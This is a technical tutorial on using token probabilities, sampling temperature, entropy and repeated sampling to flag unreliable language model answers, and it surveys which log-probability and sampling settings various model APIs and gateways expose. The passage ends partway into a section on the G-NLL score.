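# Using randomness and token probabilities to flag unreliable language model answers

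## How a model's randomness relates to its reliability

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a program called the decoder picks one, usually with some randomness. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different answers. Researchers who work on uncertainty estimation use low token probabilities, or disagreement among several answers to the same question, as signs that an answer may be a guess. A person or program can then check the answer before relying on it.

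The spread of a model's answers is an imperfect guide to its reliability. Users can widen or narrow the spread by changing a setting, without changing what the model has learned. Some questions have several good answers, so varied answers aren't necessarily wrong. And a model can give the same wrong answer every time, with a probability close to 1.

### From logits to an answer

The network receives the context, meaning the question, any instructions and whatever part of the answer already exists. From this it computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

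pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The odds of token A against token B are exp((z_A − z_B) / T), so a higher temperature shrinks the differences and a lower one magnifies them.

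For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The same logits give the following probabilities at two other temperatures (some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding).

| Temperature | A | B | C |
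|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The decoder then draws a token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the draw as a lookup. The program lays the probabilities end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number, and selects the token whose segment contains it. At temperature 1 in the example, any number below 0.67 selects A, a number between 0.67 and 0.91 selects B, and anything higher selects C. The selected token joins the context, the network computes new logits, and the cycle repeats, so an early draw can change the rest of the answer.

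The randomness in a model's output comes from sampling tokens. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the network computes the same logits every time if the weights, input and numerical conditions stay fixed. Greedy decoding removes the randomness from token selection by always choosing the most probable token. In practice, a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, since the temperature formula would require dividing by zero and software therefore treats this setting as a special case.

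Greedy decoding makes answers repeatable, but a repeatable answer can still be unreliable. Suppose the logits for answers A, B and C were 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99. Their probabilities would be nearly tied at 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, yet greedy decoding would return A on every run.

### Spread and entropy

The network computed the same logits from the same weights in all three rows of the table, so what the model has learned about the question is the same in each. The spread differs only because the user changed a setting, which means that spread alone does not show that the model lacks knowledge.

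The usual measure of spread is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when K tokens share the probability equally (1.10 nats for three tokens). In the example, the three terms at temperature 1 are 0.27, 0.34 and 0.22, which add up to 0.83 nats. Entropy is 0.44 nats at temperature 0.5 and 1.02 nats at temperature 2.

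Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, for any single distribution, raising the temperature never lowers the entropy or changes the ranking of the tokens. Comparing entropy between two questions therefore makes sense only at the same temperature.

The rule can fail for whole answers, because decoders apply the temperature to each token separately. Mattei and Loureiro construct a counterexample with two tokens. The first token has two options, with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. After the 0.51 option, the second token is also nearly a coin toss, but after the 0.49 option, one choice has a probability of 0.99. Lowering the temperature favours the 0.51 option, and therefore the branch where the second token is uncertain. With these numbers, the entropy of the pair rises from about 1.05 nats at temperature 0.5 to about 1.08 at 0.1. The effect is small in this toy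 model, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much it matters in real language models.

Even at a fixed temperature, entropy doesn't show whether an answer is correct. *Top-b* (2026), a paper on a new sampling rule, gives the common interpretation that low entropy implies the model is confident and high entropy implies it is uncertain. This is fine as a description of the distribution, but entropy is calculated only from the model's probabilities, not from whether the answer is true. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives an example of two contexts that produce the same entropy, one a familiar pattern that the model has learned well and the other an extrapolation that the training data do not support. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared the average token entropy of correct and incorrect reasoning, always computing it from the unscaled logits, and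 found that correct reasoning on hard questions did not necessarily have low entropy.

So expecting a connection between spread and ignorance requires a further reason, and the best one available comes from how models learn.

### Why missing knowledge tends to spread probability

In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Suppose a sentence is about to state the birthday of someone who appears nowhere else in the data. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the loss is ln 365, or 5.9 nats, whichever date follows. If it assigns 0.99 to one date and divides the remaining 0.01 among the others, the loss is close to zero if that date follows and about 10.5 nats if any of the other 364 does.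 Averaged over all 365 dates, the even spread has a much lower loss. Training therefore pushes a model without the relevant information to spread its probability over every answer of the right type.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, build a theory of errors around such cases. They call a fact arbitrary when no pattern in the data lets anyone derive it from other facts. This describes a property of the world, unlike the term "arbitrary answer" used below, which describes a model's output. Einstein's birthday appears many times in any large collection of text. Another person's may appear once, in an obituary, and many never appear at all.

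Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how common unseen items are, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings and 20 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to an unrecorded species is about 20%. The singleton argument applies this estimate to birthdays missing from the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in that data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model, one fresh from pretraining, to err on at least 20% of birthday facts.

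In this argument, the number of singletons, which appear only once in the training data, is a measure of how much the data left out. The argument does not depend on models forgetting the singletons, which they may well memorise.

The exact theorem has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. That last term compares two shares, of the model's own output and of the training text, that consist of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m. For illustration, set s at 0.20 and δ at 0. With 100 million examples the bound is about 18%, and with one million it drops below 8%. The round figure of 20% is the limit for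 very large data sets.

The proof of the companion result, an upper bound on the error, is more useful for detecting guesses. It constructs a calibrated learner whose error is close to the minimum. The learner memorises the facts it has seen. On every other question, it answers "I don't know" as often as the training text does and otherwise picks evenly among all the admissible answers. If it is asked for the same unseen birthday several times, its dates will differ. Real models sometimes behave similarly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday "if you know", three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong.

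The argument has several limits. It applies to arbitrary facts. In the original version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause such errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic matters like arithmetic. Those mistakes have other causes, such as false statements in the training text or a model badly suited to the task, and need not come with a wide spread. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 bound also becomes vacuous once the corpus is large compared with the number of unseen statements. The bound also need not hold for a miscalibrated model. Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), describe this as a tension, because perfect calibration on rare facts could require a model to put probability on false completions. Post-training, the later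 phase that turns a base model into an assistant, often disturbs calibration. OpenAI's histograms for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

A controlled experiment gives some idea of how much of the theoretical spread remains in a trained network. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models (44 million parameters by default) on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. Because they had generated the data, they could calculate the best possible performance of a model that knows nothing about any individual. When tested on people absent from its training data, the trained model predicted wrong attributes with more confidence than that baseline justifies, but less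 than it had for people in that data. The overconfidence appeared at the same point in training as the knowledge of individuals.

This supports using probabilities as a signal, but only within limits. A model's ignorance does show in its distribution, though less clearly than the theory of an ideal learner would suggest. Results from these small networks can't establish how clearly it shows in a model thousands of times larger, after post-training.

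### Low probability, arbitrary, wrong, or open

Much confusion in this field comes from treating four properties as one. An answer has low probability when the model assigns little probability to that exact text. It is arbitrary when another random draw, or an irrelevant change to the prompt, would have produced a different answer. The answer may also be wrong, and the question may be open, meaning that it has several good answers.

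| Question and behaviour | Low probability | Arbitrary | Wrong | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France: "Paris" in nearly every sample | No | No | No | No |
| Birthday of an obscure person: a new date each time, this one false | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same birthday: this date happens to be true | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Capital of Australia: "Sydney" in nearly every sample | No | No | Yes | No |
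| Why the sky is blue: one correct explanation, worded differently each time | Yes | No | No | No |
| Name a prime number below 20: 7, then 13, then 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Repeated sampling is good at catching errors like the false birthday. In its post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, OATML, a machine learning group at the University of Oxford, calls answers that are both wrong and arbitrary confabulations. The group tests for them by asking the question again with a different random seed and checking whether the answer changes.

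Other researchers use "confabulation" in a different but overlapping sense. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define it as a confident error that persists under every rewording, instruction and decoding setting they try. If some variant brings out the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion and treat the knowledge as accessible. By that definition "Sydney" would be a confabulation if no variant ever produced "Canberra", even though the answer is not arbitrary. The false birthday could get either label. A model that guesses evenly among 365 dates has about a 24% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 100 tries, and a lucky hit would count as accessible knowledge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the set of variants, since adding variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the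 reverse.

The model had no more basis for the birthday it got right by luck than for the false ones, and a cautious user would want a warning. But any test that compares warnings with the truth will count that warning as a false alarm.

If a model answers "Sydney" with high probability every time it is asked for the capital of Australia, it is making a stable error. Neither the answer's probability nor the agreement among samples distinguishes this error from a correct answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France.

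The sky and prime number questions risk triggering a needless warning. One explanation can be worded many ways, which splits the probability among them, so each wording scores low even though the content is the same. Semantic entropy corrects for this by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring the spread. Grouping doesn't help with the primes, because 7 and 13 are different answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the standard names for the two sources of spread. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, and further training cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and better data or a document search can reduce it. An entropy value alone does not distinguish them, so someone has to look at the question.

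Any score built from these signals can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its values. A model that reports a confidence of 0.7 on every question and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which answers to check because it is the same for all of them.

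## Finding out which probabilities and settings a model exposes

Which score a user can compute depends on what comes back with the answer. Most people reach a large model through an API, a service that accepts requests from a program and returns the model's output, and the provider decides how much of the underlying calculation to include. Before choosing a method, it is worth checking four things:

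- whether the API returns log probabilities, often called logprobs, for the tokens in the answer. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so it is 0 for a probability of 1 and −0.69 for a probability of 0.5.
- how many alternative tokens it lists at each position.
- whether it applies the temperature that the user sets.
- whether it returns the reasoning tokens, the working text that many current models write before their answer.

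In late 2026, the most capable models from OpenAI and from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offer very little of this.

### OpenAI's models

In OpenAI's models, access to token probabilities and sampling settings depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how many reasoning tokens the model writes before it responds. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model accepts temperature, top-p (a limit on which tokens the decoder may draw) and log probabilities only when the effort is "none". At any other effort, a request that includes them produces an error. *Using GPT-6* lists the same condition for the newer family, but two of those models have no "none" setting, so they don't accept these parameters.

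| Model | Temperature, top-p and log probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unavailable, because the lowest effort is "low" |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only at effort "none" |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 | Only at effort "none", which is the default |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | Unavailable |

GPT-5.4's reasoning effort defaults to "none", while GPT-6.1 Terra's defaults to "medium". If a program requests log probabilities from GPT-5.4 without setting the effort, changing only the model's name to Terra will therefore make the program send unsupported parameters.

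A log probability from Terra at "none" describes an answer that the model gave without reasoning first. If the finished application runs Terra at "medium", the score comes from a different procedure and may flag questions that the model answers correctly after reasoning.

### Anthropic's models

Anthropic has restricted its models' sampling settings in steps. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* announced that Claude Opus 4.1 would no longer accept temperature and top-p in the same request. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.7, launched in April 2026, and the later Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 reject any non-default value for temperature, top-p or top-k (which limits the draw to the k most probable tokens). Such requests return a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request.

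Later models have similar restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling parameters among the settings that cause an error, and the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit them. Some older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accept other values.

Anthropic also runs a compatibility layer, which lets programs written for OpenAI's API send requests to Claude. According to the field table in Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of the layer's guide, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if the temperature is below 1 or top-p differs from its default of 0.99. The layer lowers temperatures above 1 to 1. These models therefore always sample at temperature 1 and exclude the least probable tokens, which together hold about 1% of the probability at each step. A user can still ask a question 20 times and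 compare the answers, but can't use greedy decoding. Those 20 answers take 20 requests, because the layer returns only one answer per request. It also ignores requests for log probabilities.

Claude's reasoning is mostly hidden too. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, thinking, Anthropic's name for this stage, is always on for that model, and the thinking blocks come back empty by default. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic offers readable summaries on request but never the raw text. The API reports how many thinking tokens it billed, so a user can see how long the reasoning was. Anthropic warns that the model may decline requests to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, so asking for it is not a dependable workaround.

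Hidden reasoning matters because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning that came before it. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains on an arithmetic question lead to 12 and 40% lead to 15, and that after either chain the model writes its conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The log probability of the final number would be equally high whether the answer was 12 or 15. The uncertainty is in the reasoning tokens, so a user who can't see their probabilities has to sample the whole process again to detect it.

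### Gemini and open-weight models

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* warns that the available parameters may differ between Gemini models, so developers have to check the reference documentation for the exact model they plan to use. Access can also depend on the endpoint. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Google's own OpenAI-compatible endpoint did not recognise the field for requesting log probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash and returned a 400 error. That is an old model, and the error doesn't show whether Google's native interface would have returned the values, but it is a good reason to send a test request in the native format before ruling a model out.

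Open-weight models have published parameters that anyone can download, so people who run one on their own hardware can read every logit. They usually do this through serving software such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program that can return log probabilities with the text and lets the operator set the maximum number of alternative tokens. If a company hosts the same model behind an API, its customers get only what it chooses to return.

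Even with full control, a setting may not do what its name implies. Modular's serving software, for example, has a separate temperature for reasoning tokens. If an operator has set it, changing the ordinary temperature affects how the answer is sampled but not how the reasoning before it is sampled.

### Settings that disappear on the way

Many developers reach models through a gateway, which accepts requests in one format and forwards them to different providers. OpenRouter, a large gateway, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, which doesn't support them, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same treatment for Sonnet 5. A request that would fail if sent directly to Anthropic can therefore succeed through OpenRouter, but without the temperature the developer set.

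This can ruin an experiment without the researcher noticing. Suppose a researcher sends a question to Opus 4.7 through the gateway 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1. The temperature never actually changes, so all 40 answers come from the same distribution. If they vary, the researcher may conclude without evidence that greedy decoding is unstable on this model, or blame server-side variation (differences that arise from the server's computation). If they agree, the researcher may report, also without evidence, that the model's answers are robust to temperature.

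Like OpenRouter, the gateway Bifrost silently removes some parameters, including those for log probabilities and the random seed, from requests it forwards to Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that the company's own compatibility layer silently ignores most unsupported fields. Users can easily notice when log probabilities are missing from a response, but they can't see from the response's fields that a temperature setting was dropped.

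Sending an impossible value, such as a temperature of −5, is a quick way to check whether a setting reaches the model. If the request succeeds, some layer has discarded or changed the number. An error is less conclusive, because a gateway might reject out-of-range values but also drop valid ones.

A better check is to compare answers at two temperatures. The user sends a prompt with many acceptable replies, such as a request for a random whole number between 1 and 100, 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1. If the setting reaches the model, nearly all the answers at temperature 0 should be the same. If the answers vary equally at both temperatures, the setting probably did not reach the model. The prompt has to produce varied answers at temperature 1, because a question with one overwhelmingly probable answer will get the same answer at both temperatures.

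### Raw and adjusted log probabilities

When an API does return log probabilities, they may be raw or adjusted. Raw values come from the network's original logits, before the decoder applies the user's settings. Adjusted values come from the distribution the decoder samples from, after temperature and any truncation.

The table gives the log probabilities that each kind of interface would return for tokens A and B in the earlier three-token example, where the logits are 2, 1 and 0.

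| Temperature | Raw A | Raw B | Raw gap | Adjusted A | Adjusted B | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.41 | −1.41 | 1.0 | −0.14 | −2.14 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −0.41 | −1.41 | 1.0 | −0.41 | −1.41 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.41 | −1.41 | 1.0 | −0.68 | −1.18 | 0.5 |

Suppose a program flags any answer whose log probability is below −0.5. With adjusted values, it would accept A at temperature 1 and flag it at temperature 2, although the model is the same. Greedy decoding causes the opposite problem, because adjusted values would make every answer look certain, even one chosen in a near tie.

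Truncation has a similar effect. Google Cloud gives the example of tokens A, B and C with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a top-p of 0.5. The decoder keeps tokens from the most probable downwards until their probabilities add up to 0.5, so it can draw A or B but not C. At temperature 1, it draws A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The raw log probability for A is −1.20, and the adjusted one is −0.51. Other settings can also affect the adjusted values. For instance, Modular offers a repetition penalty, which divides the logits of tokens that have already appeared in the text.

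A user can find out which kind of log probability an API returns by sending the same prompt once at temperature 1 and once at 0.5, with truncation off. The prompt should have several plausible one-word answers, such as a request to name a fruit. The user then compares the log probabilities of the same two alternatives at the first position of each output. The comparison works only at the first position, because later tokens depend on which tokens the decoder drew before them.

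Halving the temperature doubles the gap between the two log probabilities if the values are adjusted for temperature. If they are raw, the gap stays the same apart from small numerical differences.

An unchanged gap could also mean that a gateway dropped the temperature. Counting the sampled answers shows which explanation is right. In the example above, A should make up about 87% of the draws at temperature 0.5 and 51% at temperature 2, a difference that would be hard to miss with 100 draws at each setting. If the shares change but the log probabilities don't, the API applies the temperature and returns raw values. Repeating the comparison with top-p at 1 and 0.5 tests for truncation.

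vLLM users can choose between raw and adjusted log probabilities with the logprobs_mode setting, which defaults to raw. Elsewhere, the easiest precaution is to collect log probabilities at temperature 1, with no truncation or penalties, so that the raw and adjusted values are the same.

### Truncated lists of alternatives

An API that lists alternative tokens usually returns only the few most probable ones, out of a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. These are enough to compare two leading answers, but not to calculate the entropy exactly, because the missing tokens also contribute to it.

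Suppose an API lists five tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. These sum to 0.90 and contribute 1.02 nats to the entropy. The remaining 0.10 adds the least entropy, 0.39 nats, if it is split among five tokens at 0.02 each, because no unlisted token can be more probable than the last one listed. It adds the most, 1.38 nats, if it is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The true entropy is therefore between 1.41 and 2.40 nats.

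A common shortcut is to rescale the listed probabilities to add up to 1 and calculate the entropy from the rescaled values. Here that gives 1.03 nats, which is below the lowest value the true entropy could have. The error grows with the amount of missing probability, so the shortcut understates uncertainty most on questions where the model spreads its probability widely. Adding up the listed probabilities first shows how much is missing. If they add up to 0.999, the shortcut causes little error.

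### Matching the check to the access

Each level of access in the table also permits the checks in the rows above it.

| Access | Examples | Checks it permits | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | Asking the question several times and comparing the answers; rewording the question; asking the model to state its confidence | Token probabilities and, on these models, any choice of temperature |
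| Text with log probabilities | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at effort "none" | Scoring a single answer from its token probabilities; comparing the leading alternatives; putting limits on the entropy at each token | Exact entropy, and the probability of tokens outside the list |
| Full weights | An open-weight model on the user's own hardware | Calculating exact entropy; scoring any text, including answers the model did not write; scoring reasoning tokens; recalculating probabilities at any temperature from the same logits; examining the network's internal activations | Whether the answer is true, which needs outside evidence |

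## Scoring a single answer from its token probabilities

A program that has the log probabilities of an answer's tokens can score the answer without asking the question again. For an answer of n tokens, the inputs are p₁ to pₙ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token, given the question and the tokens before it. The formulas assume raw log probabilities, or ones collected at temperature 1.

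### The basic scores

| Score | Formula | Sign of a doubtful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log probability | L = Σ ln pₜ | Far below 0 |
| Length-normalised log probability, or its equivalent, perplexity | L / n, or exp(−L / n) | Far below 0, or well above 1 |
| Lowest token probability | min pₜ | Close to 0 |
| Mean token entropy | (1/n) Σ Hₜ, where Hₜ is the entropy at position t | High |
| Smallest margin | The smallest gap at any position between the probabilities of the top two tokens | Close to 0 |

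The exponential of L is the sequence probability, the product of all the token probabilities. It is the chance that the model would write exactly this text when sampling at temperature 1. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long answers score low. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each give a sequence probability of 0.35, and thirty give 0.04. A program that flags answers below 0.1 would flag only the longer one, although its tokens are just as probable.

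Dividing L by n removes this effect. The exponential of L / n is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. Perplexity is one divided by that mean, here 1.11, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step. Perplexity and L / n always rank answers identically, so only one is needed.

An average can miss a single doubtful token because one low probability barely changes it. For example, in a 30-token sentence about a drug dose, 29 tokens might have a probability of 0.99 and one digit of the dose a probability of 0.2. The geometric mean would be 0.94, higher than for the answers whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9. The table compares all three invented answers. The entropy and margin values assume that a single alternative takes the remaining probability at each position, except at the doubtful digit, where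 the nine other digits share it equally.

| Answer | Sequence probability | Geometric mean | Lowest token | Mean entropy (nats) | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 30 tokens at 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 29 at 0.99, one at 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Only the lowest token probability and the smallest margin single out the drug dose. Mean entropy has the same weakness as the geometric mean, and even the sequence probability is higher for the dose than for the 30 tokens with probability 0.9 each.

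Scoring an answer by its least likely token also causes false alarms. A model may open with "Certainly" when "Sure" was more likely, and that harmless choice can determine the score for the whole answer. Longer answers are more likely to contain such a token.

Entropy and margin have a different weakness, which is that they ignore which token the decoder drew. If one rival digit had held the other 0.8 of the probability, the entropy at that position would fall from 2.26 to 0.50 nats and the margin would rise to 0.60. Both changes would suggest a more reliable answer, even though the decoder had drawn the less probable digit. The margin also ignores every token below second place. It is 0.10 when three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and also when one token has 0.15 and seventeen others have 0.05 each, although the second distribution is far more spread out.

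### Isolating the tokens that carry the answer

Many of these failures come from scoring words that don't matter. In "The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066", the user wants to know about the year. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, the choice of which tokens represent the answer affects the measured confidence even on multiple-choice questions. A program can isolate them as follows:

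1. Ask the model to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a named field or the first line.
2. Join the text of the returned tokens and record where each one starts and ends.
3. Find the answer in the joined text and select every token that overlaps it.
4. Add up the log probabilities of those tokens, and keep the lowest one as well.

The first token's probability is not enough to score an answer, because an answer can span several tokens. A tokenizer may split 1066 into "106" and "6", and a model can give "North" a probability of 0.95 but then split the probability of the next token about evenly between "Dakota" and "Carolina".

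Averaging even over these few tokens can hide a model's doubt about its answer. Once the model has written the first piece of a long surname, the remaining pieces are nearly certain, so they raise the average even if the model was unsure whose name to give. If the first piece has a probability of 0.3 and the next four have 0.99 each, the product is 0.29 but the geometric mean is 0.78.

Earlier words can also settle the answer before the program starts measuring. If the model writes "in the year Edward the Confessor died, 1066", the year may be nearly certain given the phrase before it, and any doubt shows up in the phrase's token probabilities. Asking for the answer first avoids this. Written reasoning before the answer causes the same problem on a larger scale.

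### Several wordings of one answer

Isolating the answer doesn't help if the model could have worded it in several ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and illustrated it with a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the right choice, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which is not an option. In another example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it ranks "Canada" first when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA".

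A model can split its probability among several wordings of the same answer, which can make a sound answer look like a guess. Suppose a model gives "USA" 0.35, "United States" 0.30, "the United States of America" 0.25 and "Canada" 0.10. The three wordings of the right answer total 0.90, but none scores above 0.35.

Holtzman and colleagues tested whether wording was responsible. For a question about why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second roughly 55 times less probable, though both are good reasons. They then put each reason first and had the model score the same words about the bar closing after it. Those words had a log probability of about −12 with either reason.

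The correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "? the answer is:". This scores even a rare phrase by how much the question raises its probability. For example, if the question raises "whirlpool bath" from 0.00001 to 0.002 and "puddle" from 0.001 to 0.01, the ratios are 200 and 10, so "whirlpool bath" is chosen. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the largest GPT-3 reached 66.7% accuracy with this ratio, 61.0% with raw probabilities and 57.4% with length-normalised ones. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, length normalisation reached 77.2% and the ratio only 53.5%.

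The correction is designed for choosing among listed options. The ratio isn't the probability that an answer is right, and computing it requires an interface that can score text the user supplies.

Competition among wordings can't always change which option scores highest. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this competition by subtracting the probability of each option's listed wording from the total probability of all its synonyms, then adding up the differences. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, all other strings together have at most 0.15. Even if they were all synonyms of the second option, its total would be only 0.45, still below the first. But a fixed threshold could flag the 0.55 answer whatever the other strings mean.

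When only one answer is available, the simplest remedy is to ask for it in a form that can be written only one way, such as a country code, a date in a set format or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, applied the lettered format to the model's own answers. The model first answers the question. A second prompt repeats the question, shows the answer as a proposal, and has the model choose (A) True or (B) False. The program then reads the probability that the next token is A, called P(True). If A has probability 0.72 and B has 0.18, with the rest on other tokens, a user can divide 0.72 by the sum of the two to get a rescaled score of 0.80.

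Because the model only chooses between two letters, the length and wording of the original answer don't split the probability being measured. This requires one more short request.

The original experiments, now dated, tested Anthropic's pretrained models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on trivia, missing words, arithmetic, maths problems and Python code. Without examples from the task in the prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) scores noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones, but they were poorly calibrated and typically near 0.5. Adding 20 graded examples to the prompt made P(True) reasonably well calibrated, and improved calibration more than the ranking of answers. Answers that scored above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general.

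Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them. This helped considerably on short answers and less on code and maths solutions, but it requires generating five answers instead of one.

Models have particular trouble grading their own work. In these experiments, models of every size were better at judging samples from smaller models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2026 finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own output than when the user presents it. This is a reason to run the check in a fresh prompt that doesn't attribute the answer to the model. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that some of their methods might work less well after post-training. A model that has learned a falsehood, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, will probably grade it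 as true.

### Weighting tokens by relevance

If a program can't isolate the answer in advance, it can try to estimate how much each token matters. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called SAR, whose token-level part, TokenSAR, needs only one answer. In the paper's example, a model asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume replies "density of an object". Nearly all the meaning is in "density", but a low probability on "of" can dominate the score.

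TokenSAR works in three steps:

1. Delete one token at a time. A separate model rates how similar the question and answer remain to the original, from 0 to 1, and the token's relevance is 1 minus that rating.
2. Divide each relevance by the sum over the answer, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Multiply each token's negative log probability by its weight, and add up the results.

With invented probabilities and relevances, the calculation looks like this:

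| Token | Probability | −ln p | Relevance | Weight | Weighted −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| of | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| an | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| object | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The weighted total is 0.20, while the unweighted mean is 0.50. If "density" had a probability of 0.2 and "of" had 0.9, the unweighted mean would still be 0.50, but TokenSAR would rise to 1.23, as a user would want.

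TokenSAR's measured gain was small. Duan and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on two question sets, with five generated answers per question. They compared the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. TokenSAR averaged 0.678, compared with 0.675 for the unweighted, unnormalised score and 0.644 for the length-normalised one. SAR's second component, which compares whole answers with one another, reached 0.727 without any token weights, so most of SAR's advantage came from having several answers.

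The relevance ratings are also only as good as the similarity model. Deleting one digit from a long number may hardly change that model's rating, even if the digit is crucial to the answer.

### Using the likelihood of the most probable answer

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that the plain sequence log probability is a sound measure of uncertainty if it is computed for the most probable answer. Their score, G-NLL, is the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer.

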